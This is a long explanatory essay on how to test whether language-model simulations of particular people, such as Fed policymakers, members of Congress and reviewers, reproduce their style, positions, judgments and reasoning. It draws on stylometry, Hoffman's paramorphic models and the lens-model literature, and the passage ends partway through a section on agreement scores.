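# Measuring how faithfully language models reproduce a particular expert's reasoning

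## What does it mean to reproduce an expert's reasoning?

A user can give a language model a real person's name, a description of them, or a large amount of their writing, and ask it to reply as that person would. The real person is the *target expert*, the model playing the part is a *simulation*, and *fidelity* is how closely the simulation matches the target. People might want a simulation, for example, to anticipate a philosopher's objection to a draft, guess how a central banker will vote, or ask a busy boss a question without taking up the boss's time. How useful the answer is depends on which features of the expert the model has reproduced, and a close match on one feature can make it harder to notice that others are wrong.

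Executives and consultants already use simulations of themselves in their work. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, used the model Claude to build one from his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications, and gave his more than 1,000 employees access to it, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). Lenny Rachitsky, who hosts a podcast about product management, sends some people who want his advice to "Lennybot", which has about 100 conversations a day. Sarah Kessler, who wrote the article, asked Lennybot how to launch a peanut brittle company. In a voice much like Rachitsky's, the bot asked who her target customer was. When she said children, it disagreed, saying she was really selling to their parents.

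Kessler did not report asking Rachitsky himself, but his answer could have matched the model's in some respects and not in others. He might have opened with the same question in the same tone, then accepted children as the answer. He might have said parents, as the model did, but because he holds that a founder should start from whoever pays, while the model was repeating the usual advice about children's products. Or both might have started from whoever pays, and Rachitsky might have reached the opposite conclusion by adding that a child can afford a small bag of candy. A single reply often cannot distinguish these cases, but a second question might. For example, if the company sold one-dollar bags outside a school, starting from whoever pays would lead to children, while the usual advice would still lead to parents.

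### Five layers of fidelity

Fidelity is therefore always fidelity in some layer, and five layers cover most of what a user could want:

- Style is vocabulary, sentence rhythm, tone and habits of hedging. The evidence is the simulated text set beside real text by the expert. Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, exists for comparisons of this kind.
- Stated positions are the views that the expert has already put on record. Anyone can check them against the record, and a simulation can get them right simply by looking them up.
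- Judgments on new cases are what the expert would conclude about something outside that record. Testing them takes a held-out case, meaning a question or decision by the expert that the model has seen neither in training nor in its prompt.
- Reasons are the considerations that lead the expert to a judgment and the weight each one carries. The expert's own explanation bears on them, and so do the ratings of people who know the expert's work. So does the pattern of answers when one feature of a case changes and the rest stay fixed, as with the one-dollar bags.
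- Changes of mind are the expert's revisions on meeting new evidence or a good objection. The evidence is a dated record. A tester can give the simulation only what the expert wrote before some reversal, then show it the result or argument that prompted the reversal, and see whether it moves as well. It should also stay put where the expert did.

Other researchers have divided the subject differently. In *TwinVoice*, a benchmark built from social media posts, chat messages and characters in novels, Du, Guo and colleagues (2025) separated what people say (opinions, memories, logic) from how they say it (words, tone, syntax). The models they tested, including GPT-5, did best on word choice and consistency of opinion, and worst on tone and recalling the person's past. Scores therefore differed within style as well as between style and content. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) defines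 persona fidelity as the extent to which a model's behaviour consistently reflects the target's psychological and stylistic characteristics, and divides it into how the speaker frames the task, the stance taken toward the listener, and linguistic style. Neither scheme covers changes of mind, so a simulation that never changed its mind would lose no marks for it. This seems a serious gap if the target is a scholar who responds to arguments.

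Some linguists would object to treating style as the outermost and least important layer. *Back in Style* (2026) uses *persona* in the sociolinguistic sense, to mean a social type that emerges from a speaker's repeated choices of expression, including the attitudes and degrees of certainty those choices convey. On that account, style creates the persona rather than disguising it. This is plausible for social types, and style can matter to an expert's claims too. An economist's "probably" is part of the forecast, so a simulation that drops it changes the claim as well as the manner. But matching an expert's style is not enough to match their conclusions, since two judges can hedge in the same way and rule differently.

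### Ways to build a simulation

The simplest method is to ask the model to "answer as" a named expert, relying on whatever it learned about that person in training. This can work only for people with a large public record, and the user cannot see what the model learned. Adding a written profile, about a page on the person's background, views and manner, helps with lesser-known experts, but it includes only what its writer thought to mention.

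In retrieval, software searches the expert's writings for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's prompt, so that the answer can be based on real text. But the search looks for passages on the same topic, and the principle that would settle a new question may be in an essay about something else. If the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) is large enough, the builder can skip the search and put the whole corpus in the prompt. Fine-tuning instead trains the model further on the expert's texts, which changes its weights. The model tends to pick up tone and habits of phrase, and its answers can't be traced to particular passages.

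Interviews create new material where the existing record is thin. The best comparison of these inputs concerns ordinary people. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours, and the researchers then simulated each person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on attitudes. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 for the simulations.

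| What the model had about the person | Survey answers it got right |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always pick the sample's commonest answer) | 59.3% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview transcript | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

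The last row is a *test–retest ceiling*. People do not always give the same answers when asked again, so a simulation should not be expected to match their answers more closely than they do themselves. The short profile did barely better than guessing the most common answer. Park and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, which reached 75.2%. However, they trained it on other participants' answers to the test questions, and someone simulating one expert has no such data.

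Having more material seems to matter much more than how it is arranged. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) is a dataset of answers by over 2,000 people to more than 500 questions. Over a dozen variations in format, prompting, model choice and preliminary fine-tuning, tested on this dataset, all gave similar accuracy.

In the results of Park and colleagues, however, the benefit of rich material differed between layers. The material, which included two hours of each participant talking about their life, improved the model's predictions of what people would say about their attitudes and personality traits. It did not improve predictions of what they would do in economic games with real money at stake, where the average error was 0.29 with interviews and surveys, 0.27 with demographics alone, and 0.21 for the participants' own second attempt.

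### Hoffman's paramorphic models

Psychologists met the gap between output and process long before language models. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, asked whether a formula could describe how a clinician weighs information. In one of his examples, judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine scores each. For each judge he then fitted a weighted sum,

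J = A₁X₁ + A₂X₂ + … + AₖXₖ,

where J is the judge's rating, the Xs are the scores, and the weights A are whatever values predict that judge's ratings best.

The formula's predictions correlated at .948 with one judge's ratings and at .829 with the other's. When the first judge rated the same profiles again some days later, the two sets of ratings correlated at only .876, so the formula did as well as the judge's own consistency allowed. Hoffman also had both judges divide 100 points among the nine scores to show how much each one mattered to them. The second judge's points agreed closely with the fitted weights, but the first judge's did not, even though the formula predicted the first judge's ratings more accurately.

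Hoffman denied that the formula showed how the first judge thinks. Even when prediction is perfect, he wrote, "one cannot conclude that the mental process has been 'discovered'". Suppose that J = X + Y predicts a judge's ratings. Then J = √(X² + Y² + 2XY) predicts them equally well, because the expression under the root is (X + Y)². The ratings therefore can't show which calculation the judge is doing. Hoffman called such models *paramorphic*, a term he took from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, but optical tests show that their crystals differ. Mineralogists call calcite a *paramorph* of aragonite. A paramorphic model likewise reproduces a judge's ratings without establishing how the judge produced them.

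A simulated expert is a paramorphic model on a much larger scale, with billions of weights in place of nine. (Later researchers let formulas like Hoffman's stand in for the judges themselves, a practice called judgmental bootstrapping.)

Asking experts how they reason doesn't reliably solve this problem. Hoffman cited a 1957 dissertation by H. T. Martin, who had interviewed five counselling psychologists about how they judged sociability. "Psychologist D" rated people from eight personality scores and gave an elaborate account of his method, in which some scores counted only in pairs and others only at the extremes. A formula based on that account correlated with his ratings at .88, while a plain weighted sum of the scores correlated at .91. Hoffman warned against concluding much from a sample of one, but in this case a simulation that followed D's explanation would be faithful to his stated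 reasons and yet predict his judgments slightly less well than the weighted sum.

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. It used records of maths tutors answering children's mistakes to compare two sets of guidance. One set came from an earlier study that had interviewed four expert tutors about their method. GPT-4o produced the other by reading 320 exchanges, each with a novice's reply and an expert's, and writing down the steps it found. Replies that followed GPT-4o's guidance scored about a quarter of a point higher on a ten-point scale. The main findings were the same when the model retrieved the examples instead of receiving them in one long prompt. The advantage was clearest in how caring and how human the replies sounded, and the gain in usefulness was not statistically significant. The study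 scored the quality of replies, not how closely they matched any one tutor's. It does support a modest claim about interviews, which is that experts leave things out when they explain themselves and that some of what they leave out is visible in what they do.

### Published text, and whether the process matters

Most simulations rest on publications rather than interviews or observed behaviour, and publications are a tidied record of thought. In a BBC talk, *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, the biologist Peter Medawar (1964) argued that a scientific paper with sound facts may still be a fraud "because it misrepresents the processes of thought" behind the work. Authors cut false starts and arrange the argument to persuade, and colleagues and referees change it further. A model trained on the result learns how the expert presents a finished argument, but may learn little about how the expert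 finds one.

One position is that a simulation only needs to match the expert's outputs to be useful. If it raises the objections the expert would raise, an author can use them to fix a draft, and how the model produced them doesn't matter. Hoffman was close to this view, since he did not require a model to resemble what actually happens inside the judge. The other position is that a model that matches the expert's outputs without reproducing the process will stop matching them on unfamiliar cases. Hoffman's two formulas can illustrate this. They agree whenever X + Y is zero or more, but when X = 1 and Y = −3, the plain sum gives −2 and the square root gives +2. Someone who had compared them only on positive scores would have thought they were interchangeable.

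*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) takes an intermediate position. It accepts that imitating the principles of reasoning can itself be a form of reasoning, much as people use shortcuts they do not fully understand, but adds that such reasoning remains brittle where understanding is missing.

In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to test the second position directly. They collected the first-author papers of 217 AI researchers, gave models each researcher's papers on earlier topics, and asked them to reason about that researcher's newest topic in the same manner. In their motivating example, a model given a researcher's past work reuses his specific methods on a new problem, while the real researcher carries over a habit of starting from the objective and distrusting shortcuts. Another model, GPT-5-nano,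 scored the results from 1 to 5. For sharing the researcher's basic way of framing problems, Llama 3.1 scored 3.03 with no papers, 3.02 with the researcher's earlier papers, 2.74 with somebody else's, and 3.55 with the researcher's own papers on the new topic. Qwen 3 showed the same pattern (3.51, 3.51, 3.28 and 4.07).

The wrong person's papers hurt performance, and the researcher's own papers helped little unless they covered the topic in question. This is consistent with the concern that models pick up subject matter more readily than ways of thinking, but it is not conclusive. Papers on the same topic contain part of the answer, so some of the improvement comes from the question being easier, and both models are well behind current ones. The researcher's own papers did help the models a little with making technical trade-offs the way the researcher tends to and with avoiding approaches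 the researcher had criticised.

The two positions are closer than they appear. Nobody can inspect an expert's mental process, so in practice the second position is also a prediction about outputs, namely that the model's will diverge from the expert's on unfamiliar questions. How much this matters depends on how the model is used. A model that answers employees' routine questions in the expert's place may seldom face one that the expert's record doesn't cover. But someone who wants the expert's criticism of a new idea is asking about something outside that record, so a good score on familiar questions is weak evidence that the model will respond as the expert would.

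Whether a model's written reasoning reflects the computation behind its own answer is a separate issue. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) approaches it by checking whether a reader of the model's explanation can predict the model's answer to an altered question.

### The dispute over "digital twin"

Companies and many researchers call these systems *digital twins*. The phrase comes from engineering, where it means a computer model of a physical object, such as an aircraft, continuously updated with sensor data from it. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, argue that current language models do not qualify as twins under any of three increasingly strict readings of the word. The behaviourist reading requires only that people who know the person recognise the outputs as that person's.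 The representational reading also requires access to the information that made the person who they are, and a single coherent character across all areas of life. The phenomenal reading adds conscious experience like the person's own.

Their most useful example concerns the philosopher Derek Parfit, who loved photography. A simulated Parfit might correctly say that he enjoyed taking photographs, but say so only because many people of his background do. The real cause might have been his trips to photograph Venice. The simulation would then give the right answer for the wrong reason, which is the difference between the third and fourth layers of fidelity.

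Some parts of Annoni and colleagues' argument are stronger than others. On the behaviourist reading, they rely on one experiment, in which readers could mostly tell the philosopher Daniel Dennett from a model fine-tuned on his writing. A better model could overturn that result. They also object that a trained model stays fixed while people change. This is true of the model's weights, but a builder can add the expert's latest papers to a retrieval collection the day they appear. Their point about missing information is harder to answer, since no archive records more than a small part of a person's life. But most users don't need a complete record. Someone who wants Parfit's view of a new argument in ethics doesn't need his views on cameras, unless those shaped his views on ethics.

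Researchers disagree about what to call a model of a particular person. Voinea, Porsdam Mann and Earp proposed "AI SIM", for a simulation of an individual mind, because they thought "twin" understated the link to one specific person. Annoni and colleagues reply that "twin" overstates the likeness and that "AI SIM" may do so too. They think it more promising to describe the models as role-players. In *From AI SIM to AI Twinning*, Jurčys, Fenwick and Minssen prefer a spectrum running from imitation through simulation and emulation to replication. Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, in *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people*, write about "digital duplicates" that can reproduce "aspects or signs" of someone's psychology. Others keep "digital twin" but define it by how the model is built. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), for example, defines it as a language model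 combined with rich information about one person, regardless of how closely the result resembles that person.

That definition is harmless among researchers, but Annoni and colleagues worry that other people may hear "twin" and believe they are dealing with the person. At least some users do not make that mistake. Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School, tried offering his AI double for student meetings, and it went badly. "They actually want to meet me," he told The Straits Times.

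## What can a test of writing style show?

Style is the easiest aspect of fidelity to test. Testing it requires samples of the expert's real writing and the simulation's, but none of the expert's time, and nobody has to decide whether an answer is right. The methods come from stylometry, which scholars developed to work out who wrote disputed texts. Its founding case is the *Federalist Papers*, essays in defence of the proposed US constitution whose authors shared a pseudonym. Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace compared how often the candidate authors used very common words. *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose* (2026) credits them with establishing that the use of such words is a stable mark of an author, largely independent of topic.

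The most useful words in a test of writing style are function words, such as articles, prepositions, pronouns and conjunctions. According to *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026), they reveal little about a text's subject, and writers choose them subconsciously. This makes them hard to fake. Punctuation can also be hard to fake. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) recounts the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. Forensic linguists could still tell his writing from hers because the two used semicolons for different grammatical purposes.

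The standard measure is *Burrows's Delta*, which the literary scholar John Burrows introduced in 2002. The analyst first counts how often each of the commonest words occurs in a text, as a share of all its words, and then standardises each frequency:

z = (f − μ) / σ,

where f is the word's frequency in the text, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its frequency across a reference collection. A z-score of 1.0 means that the text uses the word one standard deviation more than is usual. Without this step "the" would swamp everything else. Delta is the mean absolute difference between the text's z-scores and the author's:

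Δ = (|z₁ − a₁| + |z₂ − a₂| + … + |zₙ − aₙ|) / n.

Suppose a text has z-scores of 1.0, −0.5 and 0.2 for "the", "of" and "but", and the author's usual scores are 0.8, −0.1 and 0.5. The differences are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, so Δ = 0.9 / 3 = 0.3. (A real analysis would use far more than three words.)

A Delta of 0.3 means little on its own. An analyst calculates Delta for every candidate and picks the lowest, so the method always produces a name, even if the real author isn't on the list. For a simulation, it is more informative to compare its Delta from the expert with the Delta between two samples of the expert's own writing. The samples should also match in length and genre, since very short texts and comparisons across genres are among the problems that word frequencies alone do not solve. Comparing a professor's journal articles with a simulation's chat replies would have both problems.

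### Style embeddings and the problem of topic

Newer tests replace the word counts with an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Two texts count as similar when their embeddings point in nearly the same direction. To make a style embedding, developers usually train the network to place texts by one author close together and texts by different authors far apart. LUAR, a widely used example, was trained on Reddit posts.

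Authors have favourite subjects. If one person always posts about cycling and another about tax, the network can separate them without learning anything about style. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, made this shortcut harder to use. They gave the network two texts by one author from different conversations, and a third by someone else from the same conversation as the first, so that the text on the same subject was the wrong match. The resulting embeddings depended less on content. However, *StyleDistance* (2024) points out that a person may discuss the same topic in two places, so the embeddings can still reflect some of the topic. Its remedy was to train on pairs of texts that a language model had written to have nearly the same content but different styles. Older features have the same problem. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for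 Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) reports that Mikros and Argiri studied several features that were topic-neutral in theory and found that many varied with topic.

Topic can account for most of a high score. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave models a summary of a real text and asked them to write a full text from it, with either five samples of the author's writing to imitate or none. A classifier trained on human texts then listed the five most likely authors. For news articles by 50 journalists, the list included the right name for 92% of the texts that Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote with samples and 88% of those it wrote without them. Guessing would score 10%. Without samples, the model had no style to copy, so the classifier was mostly recognising each journalist's usual topics.

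General-purpose embeddings are a poor choice for measuring style because they are trained to capture meaning. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compared 40 models on 96 datasets. The best style embeddings scored about 51 out of 100. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, one of the strongest models at capturing meaning, scored 35, slightly below a simple count of function words (36). No embedding was best at every kind of task, so a result based on one embedding may not hold with another.

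### Simulated Federal Reserve policymakers

Helm and Dassori (2026), in *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, applied tests of this kind to their simulations of 17 of the 19 members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Their corpus came from 883 documents dated 2006 to 2026, including speeches, testimony to Congress, meeting transcripts and press conferences. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, condensed passages from these documents into 24,333 entries, each a single sentence stating one position. Members had between 83 entries, for Jeffrey Schmid, president of the Kansas City Fed, and 9,855, for Jerome Powell, who chaired the committee until May 2026.

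Each simulation consisted of GPT-4o mini, a short biography of the member, and up to five of the member's sentences closest in meaning to the question. Helm and Dassori asked all 17 simulations the same 30 questions on monetary policy to measure *identifiability*, or how reliably a classifier can tell which person a simulated text is meant to come from. With three retrieved sentences per question, the classifier matched an average of 48% of a simulation's answers to the right member, compared with 5.9% (1 in 17) by chance, and the lowest rate for any simulation was 30%. With the biography alone, the average was 13%, and five simulations fell below chance.

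*Detectability* is how reliably a classifier can tell simulated text from the person's real text, so a lower score is better. For each member, the researchers held out 40 of the real sentences, showed the simulation the first half of each, and had it write the rest. They defined detectability as

τ = 1 − R(best) / R(chance),

where R(best) is the error rate of the best classifier and R(chance) is the error rate of guessing, which is 0.5 when half the texts are real. If the best classifier is wrong 38.5% of the time, τ = 1 − 0.385/0.5 = 0.23, which was the average with three retrieved sentences. A classifier that can only guess gives τ = 0, and one that is never wrong gives τ = 1. In practice the score does not reach zero even for genuine text, because any two batches of a member's own sentences differ a little. That comparison gave a floor of 0.15. With the biography alone, detectability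 was about 0.5.

Simulations that did well on one measure did not reliably do well on the other (rank correlation −0.17, statistically indistinguishable from zero). Schmid's simulation had the least material and was the most identifiable, at 93%, while Powell's had the most and was among the least identifiable. Helm and Dassori suggest that this is because the chair and the governors usually hold closely aligned views. If so, a low score may be correct, because a faithful simulation of somebody who talks like the rest of the committee should be hard to identify.

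There are reasons to discount both figures. The identifiability test compares the simulations only with each other, not with the real members, so 17 crude caricatures could score close to 100%. In the detectability test, the "real" sentences were GPT-4o mini's paraphrases of what members had said, so the classifier was largely comparing two sets of GPT-4o mini's prose. The detectability score also depended on how much of each sentence the simulation saw, rising to 0.55 when it saw only the first tenth. The classifiers used a general-purpose embedding rather than one designed to measure style. The results are probably better evidence that the simulations make the same kinds of points as the members than that they sound like them.

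A separate check did use evidence from outside the simulations. Fed watchers call members hawks if they favour higher rates to contain inflation, and doves if they favour lower rates to protect jobs. Helm and Dassori wrote five typical statements for each camp, placed the simulations' answers on a line between the two sets, and compared the resulting order of 16 members with their reputations in the news. Kendall's rank correlation was 0.63, meaning the two orders agreed on roughly four out of every five pairs of members. The retrieved sentences alone scored much lower (0.23 to 0.32). But averaging the embeddings of everything in a member's corpus, with no simulation, also scored 0.63, so a good summary of the record could recover the members' positions about as well as the simulations did.

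The simulations did less well at predicting actual decisions. The researchers gave them the current inflation, unemployment and interest-rate figures for each of 32 meetings from 2022 to 2025, and let them retrieve only statements that were already public. When the simulations voted directly on whether to raise, hold or cut rates, the result matched the committee's decision 53% of the time, only two more meetings than always predicting a hold (47%). Placing their answers on the hawk–dove line and fitting a classifier to the committee's average position did better, at 69%. But repeating the previous meeting's decision scored 78%, and for meetings after GPT-4o mini's training data ends, the classifier did no better than always predicting a hold. These were group decisions, and GPT-4o mini is now an old model, so the result doesn't rule out that a newer one could predict an individual member's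 vote. It does show that simulations can do well on likeness tests and still predict decisions poorly.

### Simulated members of Congress

Helm, Chen and colleagues (2025) had already tried a similar approach on the US Congress in *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress*, using a database of more than 3 million of members' tweets and retweets. They gave Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, a member's name, the first 20 characters of a real tweet and one similar earlier tweet, and asked it to complete the unfinished tweet. For 16 of the 100 members they sampled, a classifier could separate simulated tweets from real ones no better than it could separate two batches of real tweets.

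They also used the simulations to predict votes on 13 bills. ChatGPT wrote 20 questions about each bill, and the simulated members answered them in tweets. A classifier then predicted each member's vote from the votes of members whose simulations answered most similarly. Its median accuracy was 87%, compared with 62% when it used the real tweets the software had retrieved for the same questions.

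The gap suggests that the model added something to those tweets, though not necessarily an understanding of how a particular member thinks. The prompt included the member's name, which may well have been enough for the model to identify the party. The method did worse on some bills than assuming that everyone would vote with their party, but better on bills where that assumption failed. It also requires other members' votes on the same bill. The 87% is therefore decent evidence that the simulated answers separate members by their politics, but much weaker evidence that any one simulation would match its member's view of a bill unaided.

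### Is style the easy part?

In the TwinVoice results of Du and colleagues, language models did better on consistency of opinion than on tone, which does not fit well with the natural assumption that they pick up a person's style first and their judgment later, if at all. The models were also better at recognising a person's replies than at writing them. Given four replies, GPT-5 picked the real one 71% of the time, averaged over the three kinds of material. When it wrote its own reply, a judge preferred that reply to three wrong ones 48.5% of the time, where chance is 25%. The judge was also GPT-5, which may have favoured its own prose. In a small comparison on 50 social media questions, three human annotators voting together scored 66% and GPT-5 scored 60%, a difference of only three answers.

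Language models have had difficulty imitating ordinary people's writing. Wang and colleagues used a second classifier to judge whether a model's text and the real text on the same content had the same author. With five samples to imitate, the models passed at least about 95% of the time for news and email, but only about 20% of the time for blogs. Increasing the number of samples from two to ten made little difference. Some of the success with news may have come from the topic, as the journalists' example shows.

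Zeng and Nini removed much of that advantage. They chose one source text each for emails, text messages and tweets, and had GPT-4o rewrite it in the style of many people, using samples of their writing. For three of their six authorship tests, they also replaced content words with grammatical labels, leaving function words and punctuation in place. All six tests rejected most of the imitations, and elaborate prompts did no better than a one-sentence instruction. Some tests rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than they rejected writing by other people. One likely reason is that people reuse the same words and constructions, while GPT-4o varied its vocabulary too much.

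Machine text doesn't always have a more varied vocabulary than human text. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) describes an editing task in which GPT-4o's summaries for children had a less varied vocabulary than those that people edited. But GPT-4o's summaries were also nearly twice as long, and longer texts tend to repeat more words.

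More recent models did not do much better in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026). Gupta and Ishihara chose 100 Amazon reviewers with very consistent styles, gave six models three reviews by each person, and asked for a new review of a different kind of product. On the LUAR embedding, real reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, and reviews by different people were 0.37 apart. An imitation passed if it was within 0.26 of the person's reviews.

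| Model | Average distance from the target's reviews | Imitations that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.30 | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.45 | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.48 | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.49 | 1.5% |

GPT-5.2 Pro, the sixth model, also failed every time. Most of the models were further from the reviewer they were imitating than a random other reviewer would have been. Gemini did best, partly because it copied from the samples. With the simpler prompt, Gupta and Ishihara found 743 sentences in its reviews that exactly matched the samples, compared with 58 exact matches between different reviews by the same people. Telling it not to copy reduced the number only to 690. A tester who looked only at the embedding would have mistaken this copying for skill at imitation. The models did better with people who wrote consistently, but a distinctive style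 made no reliable difference.

These findings may not apply to well-known experts, whose work models have seen in training. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked current models to name the author of a single text, with no web search and no list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 unpublished peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the writers of 92% of stories by authors it reported knowing well, but of fewer than 2% of texts by people it reported not knowing at all. A model that can recognise someone's writing has some of what it needs to imitate it. However, subject matter also helps with recognition, and TwinVoice suggests that writing the reply is harder.

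The same models are good at spotting machine-written text. Desai and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Those models were not imitating anyone, but the result suggests that each developer's models have a recognisable style, which they would have to suppress to imitate someone else.

So style seems difficult to reproduce, at least for models working from a prompt. They can match an expert's word choice fairly easily, but tone, habits of repetition and the use of function words are harder. A reader who notices a favourite phrase may not notice that the rest of the style is wrong.

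### What a pass and a fail license

Matching an expert's style cannot establish that a simulation shares the expert's judgment. A simulation could pass a test based on a Delta that uses only function words and still be wrong about every decision. For example, changing "raise" to "cut" in "The committee should raise rates" reverses the advice but leaves every function word, and therefore the Delta, the same.

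A mismatch in style does not show that a simulation has the expert's judgment wrong. A French translation of an economist's paper keeps its conclusions but replaces all its function words. A research assistant who has worked with the economist for years might predict her objections accurately but write them in his own style. Someone who wants criticism of a draft therefore has little reason to reject a simulation just because it sounds like a chatbot. But wording does matter when it conveys part of the claim, such as how certain the expert is.

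Low identifiability can be more worrying than high detectability, which may reflect only the model's house style. If two members of a committee disagree about inflation but their simulations give interchangeable answers to questions about it, at least one simulation misrepresents that member's view. A high identifiability score shows only that the simulations differ from one another. To learn whether they differ in the way the experts do, a tester has to compare the simulations' answers with the experts' actual decisions.

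## Can the simulation predict what the expert would decide?

A tester can collect cases that an expert has already decided, ask the simulation to decide them too, and count the matches. Psychologists ran similar tests for decades on formulas built to imitate people's judgments, and some of the formulas produced better decisions than the people they imitated.

### The lens model and judgmental bootstrapping

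Hoffman's weighted sums predicted what a judge would say. The *lens model* also covers whether the judge was right. It describes someone who cannot see an outcome directly and has to infer it from cues, as a doctor infers from a biopsy how long a patient will live. A researcher fits two weighted sums to the same cues, one to predict the judge's ratings and one to predict the real outcomes. An equation then splits the judge's accuracy into parts:

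r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

- r is the judge's accuracy, meaning the correlation between the ratings and the outcomes.
- Rₑ is how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcomes. It is low if the outcomes depend on luck or on things the cues leave out.
- Rₛ is how well a weighted sum predicts the judge's own ratings. It falls if the judge is inconsistent, or follows a rule that no weighted sum can express.
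- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two sums. It shows how close the judge's weights come to the best ones.
- C is the correlation between the parts of the ratings and of the outcomes that the sums fail to predict. If it is above zero, the judge has noticed something real that the sums miss.

Judgmental bootstrapping replaces the judge with the weighted sum that predicts the judge's ratings. The sum's accuracy is G·Rₑ. Because it applies the same weights every time, Rₛ and the second term both drop out of the equation, so the sum loses any skill the second term captured. The sum is therefore more accurate than the judge when the judge loses more accuracy through inconsistency than they gain from that skill.

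*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) checked how often this happens. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had used personality test scores to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Many clinicians believed that the diagnosis depended on complicated patterns in the scores, which should have favoured people over weighted sums. For the typical clinician, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08, giving an accuracy of 0.28. The typical clinician's formula had an accuracy of G × Rₑ = 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31.

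That gain is small, but for 86% of the clinicians, the formula was more accurate than the person, even though it had learned only from that person's ratings, not from the real diagnoses. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the clinicians 72% of the time. His explanation was that clinicians, unlike formulas, have off days. Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians also cancels out off days, and the average scored 0.35, slightly better than a formula fitted to it (0.33).

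Later research suggests that experts gain less from the substitution than beginners do. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined results from 52 judgment tasks. The formula did better than the people on 42 of them, and the average gain in correlation was 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, and the gain for experts is too small to distinguish from zero.

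### What a successful formula has captured

Goldberg thought the formula kept the clinician's strategy and removed the random error. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports a test of that explanation. Dawes and a colleague built formulas whose weights had random sizes but the correct direction, so a higher exam score always helped a student. If the original formulas worked because they had captured the judges' expertise, the random ones should have done worse.

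On average, formulas with random weights did about as well as formulas fitted to the experts' ratings. In one of the five datasets, an admissions committee at the University of Oregon had rated applicants to a graduate programme, and teachers later rated the students who got in. The committee's ratings correlated with the teachers' at only 0.19 (based on just 23 students). A formula fitted to the committee's ratings scored 0.25, random weights averaged 0.39, and equal weights scored 0.48. Part of the reason is that different weights can produce similar rankings. If X and Y are unrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80, so two people with opposite priorities will rank most candidates in a similar order.

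The same arithmetic can raise a simulated expert's rate of agreement with the real one. A simulated admissions officer who likes good grades and strong references will agree with most real admissions officers about most applicants, even if they all weigh those two things differently. So a high rate of agreement may show only that the model knows which considerations count for and against something, which is common knowledge in most fields. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (2026) makes a related criticism of the lens model tradition, arguing that it came to study how accurate judges were and neglected the process behind their judgments.

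The formulas also had an easier task than a simulated expert does, because somebody had already chosen the cues and turned them into numbers. Dawes thought that people are best at this part and bad at combining the cues. He cited a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula combining the features they had recorded from the slides did. A simulated researcher asked to criticise a draft has to spot the features that matter, and the success of formulas gives little reason to expect that it will.

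Predicting the expert's answer is also different from predicting the right answer. If a simulated economist forecasts inflation more accurately than the real economist does, it is a less faithful simulation than one that reproduces the economist's errors. A user should prefer the more accurate simulation only if they want the right forecast rather than that economist's forecast.

### Four ways to score agreement

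*Raw agreement* is the share of questions on which the simulation gives the same answer as the person. For ratings on a scale, researchers often divide the average error by the scale's range and subtract the result from one. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the simulation answers 6, the score is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Raw agreement depends heavily on the questions, since almost any simulation will do well if nearly everybody gives the same answer.

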